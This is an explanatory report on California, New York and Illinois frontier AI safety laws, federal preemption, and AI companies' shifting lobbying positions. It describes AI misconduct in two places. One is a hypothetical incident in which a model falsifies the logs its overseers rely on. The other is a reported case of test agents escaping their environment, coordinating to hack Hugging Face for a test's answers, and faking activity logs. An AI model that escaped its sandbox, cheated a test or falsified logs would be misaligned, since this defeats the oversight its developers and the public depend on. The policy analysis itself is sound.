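# How the AI industry responds to state laws on frontier AI, and where regulation may go if Washington does not act

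## What do state frontier AI laws require, and what is preemption?

State frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted one. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Congress has set no national rules for these companies and has so far not used its power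 of preemption, which allows federal law to displace state law.

The three acts are similar. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and when he signed SB 53 he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed that blueprint, amending its act to replace the text the legislature had passed with one very like California's. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", the spread of California's rules to other states. SB 315 repeats whole paragraphs of SB 53 but goes further. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights its yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires.

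Commentary on these laws contains many errors, partly because the bills changed so much before they were signed. The authoritative sources for the details are the enacted texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

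### Which companies and models fall under the laws

State frontier AI laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and uses across many kinds of task. Ten thousand chips that each performed a quadrillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are later rounds of training that adjust an existing model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

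A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. If it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. The law does not cover firms that only use, host or build products on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

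Outsiders can't say exactly how many companies this covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also states that no current model passes 10^26. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a company must have trained a frontier model, or started training one, to count as a frontier developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that three models were over the line as of May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The state laws won't replace these estimates with exact figures, because they don't require developers to disclose a new model's training compute. The companies' names should become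 public in 2027, when New York and Illinois will start requiring large frontier developers to register and will publish lists of those that have.

Brookings reports a concern that companies will avoid the fixed thresholds by training models with just under 10^26 operations or by arranging their business to keep annual revenue under $500 million. Counting affiliates' revenue makes the second harder. The definitions also don't cover a small, cheap model that turns out to be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

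Catastrophic risk is the only kind of risk the laws address, and they define it narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of a few specific things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
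- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, and harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count either. CSIS points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. None of the three states' laws covers these societal risks.

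Because a model on the internet is available in every state, a single large state has leverage over its developer. RAISE applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it covers a company in San Francisco with customers in Buffalo. The company could withdraw from New York, but it's hard to imagine a major developer giving up a market of that size to avoid publishing a document. SB 53 has no such clause, but California hardly needs one, because most of the major developers operate there. Brookings draws a comparison with the California Consumer Privacy Act and expects companies to use the same safety practices in every state.

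That seems right for most of what these laws require. A company writes one set of safety procedures for a model and publishes them on its website, where people in any state can read them. It is less right for filings, because each state has its own agency, registration rules and deadlines, and these add up. Industry calls this a patchwork, meaning many differing state laws that apply to the same product.

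### What a large frontier developer must do

The core duty is to publish a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", explaining how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. All three acts list the same ten topics for it. The developer must state the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief would need to copy it), the use of outside assessors, incident response, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight.

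All three acts leave the thresholds to the developer, which writes its own standard and can be fined by the state for breaking it. None of them bars the release of a model, however dangerous. The RAISE bill that the New York legislature first passed would have banned deploying a model where that would create an "unreasonable" risk of mass harm (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*), but the amendment dropped the ban. A company may also loosen its standard, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A vague promise is hard to break, so a good deal depends on how specific companies choose to be. New York's act is slightly stricter on this point because it requires the framework to describe the company's approach "in detail", a phrase missing from the other two.

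Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than its release. A smaller frontier developer's report need only include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

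SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. An earlier draft would have made companies publish these assessments, but the final version keeps them confidential. Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing about that draft, observed that no major developer was then publishing any.

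The table sets out the main terms as the statutes give them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for large frontier developers | More than $500 million a year, with affiliates | More than $500 million a year, with affiliates | More than $500 million a year, with affiliates |
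| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Published documents | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model; audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
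| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | None in the act | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks, plus a wider ban on retaliation |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly compliance audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Up to $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
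| Enforcing body | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | Attorney General; the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the act |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework duty from 1 January 2028 |

Several of these entries contradict well-known summaries. CSIS says Illinois has a 15-day reporting period, but the statute sets 72 hours. CSIS also says SB 53 applies from January 2027. The correct date is 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states; the 2027 dates in the act are deadlines for reports by state agencies. Brookings quotes RAISE penalties of $10 million and $30 million, which come from the original bill. The amendment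 cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

Fines of that size won't deter developers on their own. A company with $500 million in revenue, right at the threshold for a large frontier developer, would pay at most 0.2% of that for a first violation. The main penalty clauses also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish transparency reports, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so. A large developer may well worry more about a public lawsuit by a state attorney general than about the fine.

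New York and Illinois add administrative provisions that California lacks. Large frontier developers must register, name their main owners, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. They face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file. New York's office can also write regulations, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements when it does, so the duties under RAISE could grow without another vote in the legislature.

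New York is weakest on whistleblower protection. California and Illinois both forbid frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Both also require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. A covered employee is only someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most engineers at an AI company. Illinois partly closes this gap with a provision in its general Whistleblower Act that protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. California gives covered employees a stronger position in court. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence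 that it would have acted the same way without the report, and a successful plaintiff can recover attorney's fees.

Illinois's SB 315 requires a compliance audit, in which a third party checks whether the developer has done what the act's framework and disclosure section demands, and reports on its internal controls and any material deviations. CSIS describes the act as making third-party model evaluations compulsory, but it doesn't require these outside tests of how dangerous a model is. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Auditors get access to unredacted material, though the developer may require them to read it on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit should catch a developer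 that ignores its own commitments, but a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework would pass.

### One incident, three deadlines

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which the three acts define identically. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, that results in death or bodily injury; and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

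Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large frontier developer find that a model working on the company's own code has been falsifying the logs its overseers rely on. No one had set it a test. The safety team concludes that the behavior makes a catastrophe materially more likely, though it has harmed nobody yet. That is a critical safety incident in all three states, and the company now has the following reports to file:

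- **New York:** to the office in the Department of Financial Services, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.
- **Illinois:** to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and also to the Attorney General, by the same hour on Thursday.
- **California:** to the Office of Emergency Services, by Tuesday 16 March.

Incident reports contain much the same information everywhere. The company gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and a short, plain description. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company could send the same text to every agency, so writing the report is less of a burden than deciding by Thursday what happened.

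If the engineers find instead that the model's actions pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March to tell a suitable authority, which may be a police force or a public safety agency, depending on the circumstances. The acts are not entirely clear on whether this warning can replace the ordinary report, so a cautious lawyer would send both.

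Companies rarely discover an incident all at once. Suppose engineers see odd logs on Monday but can't confirm the deception until Friday. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which could well be Monday. New York's law lists two starting points, that one or the company's own determination that an incident has occurred, and a developer would be rash to assume it can use the later one. California allows 15 days from discovery. In practice, the shortest deadline will govern, and a company that meets the Illinois deadline will have its California report ready long before it is due. If the same thing had happened on Monday 7 December 2026, only California's law would have been in force, and the company would have had until 22 December to report.

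Some alarming events do not have to be reported. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was killed or injured as a result, the theft alone would not meet the definition of a reportable incident. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, reproduced in full by AGORA, uses a broader definition that includes a theft of weights leading only to property loss. An employee could therefore have legal protection for raising a danger from such a theft even if the company had no duty to report it.

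Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in California, New York and Illinois, though the agencies may pass them to other parts of government. The public gets only a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information, so it may never learn which company filed a report. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

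### Federal stalemate and federal preemption

People who say that Washington has blocked AI regulation can mean two quite different things, and the difference decides whether the state laws survive.

One is a federal stalemate, in which Congress passes neither national frontier AI rules nor preemption. The three acts then stay in force, other legislatures can copy or exceed them, and the strictest large state tends to set the standard for everyone. Pritzker complained about this situation at the signing of SB 315, saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that convergence among the states could produce a "de facto" national standard in place of a federal one. That describes California, New York and Illinois fairly well today, except on audits.

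The other is federal preemption, in which Congress acts and blocks the states. Federal law is supreme over state law under the US Constitution, so a federal statute can override state rules on the same subject. States also preempt their own cities' rules. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state of Illinois. One of SB 53's closing clauses provides that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

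How much state law preemption removes depends on how Congress writes it. A federal statute could replace the state duties with equal or stronger national ones, or set a minimum and let states go beyond it. It could also void the state laws and put nothing in their place. A moratorium is a temporary version of this last option, a federal ban on passing or enforcing state AI laws for a set period. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium in 2025, but the Senate voted it down 99 to 1.

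All three acts let developers meet state requirements by following federal rules, an arrangement sometimes mistaken for preemption. State agencies can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter, and a developer that opts in and follows it satisfies the state's rule. In California and New York, this covers only incident reports, and New York still requires copies. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. In each case the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough, a decision that preemption would take away from it.

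In a stalemate, the developer with the falsified logs would have to make the three sets of filings described above, and perhaps more as other states legislate. If Congress preempted the state laws and substituted a federal one, the developer might have to file a single report with a federal agency. If Congress preempted the state laws and imposed no duties of its own, no frontier AI law would require the developer to tell a government about the logs.

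## How did AI companies and trade groups move from opposing state bills to backing some of them?

OpenAI opposed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024. By September 2026 it supported the laws of all three states and was asking California to make SB 53 stricter. Anthropic's position changed less, from qualified approval of the 2024 bill to an endorsement of SB 53 a year later. Trade groups moved least, and several still opposed SB 53 after lawmakers had cut much of what the groups disliked. The bills changed a great deal over the same period, which explains part of the apparent change in the companies' views.

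### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, which would have gone much further than any of the laws now on the books. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025), the bill covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a "kill switch" to fully shut down the system if the model proved dangerous. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, using standards set by a new state Board of Frontier Models.

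Under the bill, a developer whose model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Operators that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model, with fines starting at $50,000 for violations.

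The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered against the bill. The Verge Today reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Google, warned that the bill would "hamstring innovation". Eight California members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the local news site Mission Local. But an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists "a host of tech companies" among the bill's supporters.

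Wiener replied to OpenAI that Congress had not acted and that he doubted it would, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He saw no reason for companies to leave California, since the bill applied to any company doing business there. He also said the bill only required large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", testing their models for catastrophic risk.

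Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. After lawmakers amended the bill, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". This approval fell well short of campaigning for the bill, and a year later the company was still criticizing its "prescriptive technical mandates".

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. But he left room for state regulation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. The next bill, SB 53, reserved its heaviest duties for companies above a revenue threshold instead of extending them to smaller developers, which suggests that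 scope wasn't the real difficulty. It also left out SB 1047's shutdown duty, ban on risky releases and rules for computing providers.

### How SB 53 shrank

OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to avoid separate state rules. In March it asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws. The Verge Today pointed out that there were effectively no federal rules to replace them.

In August OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency. He had in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models under agreements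 with developers. Lehane argued that CAISI, unlike a state, could run tests that require national security expertise and sensitive information. In a public post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California environmental law that it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

Although the letter doesn't mention SB 53, its proposal would have left the bill with little effect. The EU code contains duties comparable to the bill's, but a CAISI agreement, as Lehane described it, commits a company to having its models tested for capabilities that matter to national security. That testing is useful, but the agreement doesn't oblige the company to publish a safety framework or report incidents to California.

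Newsom had meanwhile commissioned a report from a working group led by three academic and policy figures, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The report was published in June 2025 with the motto "trust but verify", and Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to put it into practice. In July the bill gained a requirement for independent audits from 2030. By 5 September lawmakers had removed that requirement, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and made some kinds of incident reportable only if someone had been hurt.

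The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to "opposition concerns". The working group's report can't be the reason, because several of the cuts contradict it. The group had recommended independent evaluation and protection for contractors, and had cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

It is harder to establish who asked for which cut. Wiener told reporters that he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. But his spokesman said that Anthropic provided technical assistance and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the whistleblower clause, arguing that protecting too many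 insiders might lead to bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets.

Anthropic was the only large developer to endorse the narrowed bill before it passed. In its support letter, which the committee reprinted, the company said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It also argued that without a legal minimum, labs might cut back their own safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals. Anthropic still preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Google took no public position. OpenAI did not support the law until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

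Trade groups split between outright and conditional opposition. On the committee's list for its hearing of 11 September 2025, these groups opposed the bill:

- Business Software Association
- Chamber of Progress
- Consumer Technology Association
- Los Angeles County Business Federation
- Silicon Valley Leadership Group

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed the bill unless it was amended. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes.

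The chamber, the computer association and TechNet set out their conditions in a joint letter. They thanked Wiener for earlier amendments and asked for more, including stronger protection for trade secrets and 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also wanted the bill to cover risky models regardless of the developer's size, citing China's DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The industry was not negotiating as a bloc. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom for nearly the opposite, an exemption for smaller developers.

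### New York's rewrite and the Illinois audits

New York's RAISE Act went through similar cuts, mostly after the legislature had voted. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had first proposed requiring developers to hire third-party auditors. An early amendment removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rest of the bill passed in June 2025 over the objections of the industry groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

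The American Innovators Network then spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads in about two months, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some of the ads included a form letter for readers to send to the governor. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his child safety bill two years earlier.

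OpenAI and Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), lobbied Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) describes her December proposal, which replaced the entire bill with SB 53's language almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed this from its own sources. The proposal also dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models, The American Prospect reported.

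In her signing memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism is fair for a phrase like "unreasonable risk". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also lists lower fines among the changes, which her complaint doesn't explain because the original $10 million fine was already specific.

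New York lawmakers considered California's law too watered down to accept, and they kept some differences. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports comes from their bill, as does the higher penalty for repeat violations, though the amount was reduced. The San Francisco Public Press at first credited the sponsors with saving the act's stronger provisions, but later called the two states' laws "nearly indistinguishable" in effect. The later description is more accurate about developers' duties. Tech:NYC (2025), a group representing the city's technology companies, welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

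Illinois went further than earlier states in July 2026, when it enacted SB 315. The law requires yearly audits from 2028, two years before the audit requirement that California deleted would have taken effect. OpenAI supported the bill. Nine days after Governor Pritzker signed it, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits, safety frameworks and incident reports as three core elements that states should share.

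He limited his support in the same post, warning of "policy creep" and telling states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In April, OpenAI had also backed a state bill to protect developers from liability, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

The table shows what became of four contested items in each bill, and who objected to them by name.

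| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Objectors on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly; lost with the veto | Added July 2025, to start in 2030; deleted September 2025 | In the bill as introduced; deleted by amendment | Kept, yearly from 2028 | None named |
| Whistleblower cover | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members; lost with the veto | Began with employees, contractors and board members; ended with safety staff only | Employees and contractors in an early version; none in the act | Safety staff, plus a wider ban on retaliation | California Chamber of Commerce, Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet |
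| Maximum penalties | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats; lost with the veto | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | Cut from $10 million and $30 million for repeats to $1 million and $3 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Same three groups, on SB 53 |
| Shutdown duty | Required; lost with the veto | None | None | None | None named |

Audits are the most surprising gap in the last column. CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to them in New York but doesn't say from whom, and nobody in California's Capitol has taken credit for removing them there. The three trade groups' objection to penalties is on record only because they kept complaining after the penalties were reduced, arguing that even $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error. On whistleblowers, they argued that existing California law was robust and that one industry should not have special rules. The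 kill switch, which CSIS describes as one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, is the only one of the four items that none of the later bills revived.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, which drew on an investigation by the research nonprofit METR. Some agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

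SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Loss of control counts under the act only if somebody is hurt, and the test for deception is also hard to meet. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature first passed had a looser test: an incident had to be reported if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An escape and break-in by hundreds of agents might well have met that test.

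The episode reopened the argument over Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. Wiener, by then running for Congress, said the bill would have covered the incident. That is plausible, since its duties began before training, but it's much harder to show that the bill would have prevented the hack. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which was designed to be updated. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna repeated that regulation belonged at the federal level.

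OpenAI responded by asking for more regulation. On 21 August it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. It defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack but would leave out many other ways a model might misbehave.

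Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had followed OpenAI's conduct during the fight over SB 53, called the company's claim to have supported the law "a little funny". He welcomed the request anyway, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. California's legislature had little time to act on the request because its session was in its last days.

On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four more California bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with independent assessors and AI auditors, SB 1119 sets safeguards for children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 requires screening of gene synthesis orders. Lehane described all four as on their way to Governor Newsom, although The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Newsom had signed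 two the day before. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI in November, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

### Why positions changed

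The simplest explanation, which fits 2025 well, is that the bills came to match what developers already did. Anthropic gave this as a reason for endorsing SB 53, and CSIS found that, among six state bills, the most demanding failed and the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But OpenAI withheld its support until SB 53 was law, even though Anthropic's letter listed it among the labs that already took a similar approach. Wiener had also made much the same case for SB 1047, without success. That bill combined familiar safety tests with a release ban and penalties that grew with the cost of the model.

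The explanation partly fits 2026 too. By September, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluation, so it was asking California to require everyone to do something it had begun to do itself.

Deadlock in Congress gave companies another reason to accept state law, one they cite themselves. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in its September announcement to support state legislation until Congress acts. Yet Congress was no more active in 2024, when OpenAI cited the need for federal rules as a reason to oppose a state bill. After the Senate rejected the moratorium in 2025, companies could no longer count on Washington to override state laws soon, so it made sense to shape them instead. The San Francisco Public Press similarly argues that lobbyists who had failed to get a national standard got "something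 almost as good" from closely aligned state laws. That fits OpenAI's letter to Newsom and its lobbying in New York, but it doesn't explain why the company later asked for stricter rules than the states had passed.

The Hugging Face hack came too late to have started the shift toward backing state bills. On 2 June 2026, weeks before the hack was disclosed, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Lehane's praise for the Illinois audits also came before the disclosure. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, but no public evidence connects that to its lobbying. Concern about AI capabilities was already rising. CSIS dates a marked change in the White House's attitude to April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find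 thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

From August onward, the case that incidents drove the shift is much stronger. OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 closely matches the details of the hack. In mid-July Lehane wanted states to leave technical reviews to federal experts, but eight weeks later he endorsed a California process for approving independent assessors, though he still preferred a federal one. OpenAI also had its reputation to consider. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the request could help the company show regulators and investors that it favored safe development. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

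The remaining explanation is that uniform rules suit large firms commercially. OpenAI has consistently sought them, first through preemption in March 2025, then through recognition of federal and European frameworks that August, and then through a New York law that copied California's. By 2026 it called the last method "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together act as a national standard. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, observes that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wanted to override state laws while the company praised those laws. In her view, the consistent concern is who writes the rules.

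A stronger version of the commercial argument is that large firms want strict rules to burden their rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he said the protections might also be needed. In 2025, when OpenAI was arguing for fewer state rules, it made the same point about costs and said, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Under the current laws, however, most of the burden starts at $500 million in revenue, so small startups are largely unaffected. The most exposed companies are labs growing past that threshold.

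A desire for uniform state laws doesn't explain OpenAI's support for SB 315 either. If OpenAI had wanted only uniformity, it would have asked Illinois to copy California's law and leave out the audits.

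## Where do the leading developers now disagree about state law?

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, but they disagree about whether other states should go further. OpenAI wants them only to copy it, whereas Anthropic has backed stricter bills while Congress has not acted. The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a bill that would require large frontier developers to hire outsiders to test their models for catastrophic risk, which no US state requires yet. Anthropic supports the proposal, and OpenAI and Google oppose it.

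### Matching laws or stricter ones

OpenAI's strategy, reverse federalism, is for states to pass matching laws. Lehane conceded in July 2026 that legislatures often add other provisions to win votes, but he considered only three elements essential: incident reports, independent audits, and a published safety framework with risk assessments.

He gave several reasons for stopping there. Differing laws are hard for regulators to enforce and take up resources that developers could spend on safety. Congress could more easily build a federal law from matching state laws, and that law could then support international rules. His most specific argument, which he had also made to Newsom in 2025, was that the federal government has the specialists and classified systems that highly technical reviews can require. He also didn't want states "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country".

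OpenAI backed the audits that set Illinois apart from other states, so the argument for uniformity can't alone determine where states should stop. The argument about expertise does set a limit. Lehane accepts that a state can check whether a company follows its own rules, but he wants the federal government to lead model testing through CAISI. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers, so if Washington doesn't act, no law would require a company to submit to testing. Lehane also wants a federal law to include security standards and whistleblower protections, which aren't on his list for the states.

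Anthropic has backed increasingly strict state bills. SB 53 did not require an outside audit, SB 315 added a yearly one, and the Massachusetts proposal would add tests of the models themselves. Anthropic's reasons have also changed. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53 because the bill made existing industry practice compulsory, but by September 2026 it was arguing that a developer's own assessment isn't enough.

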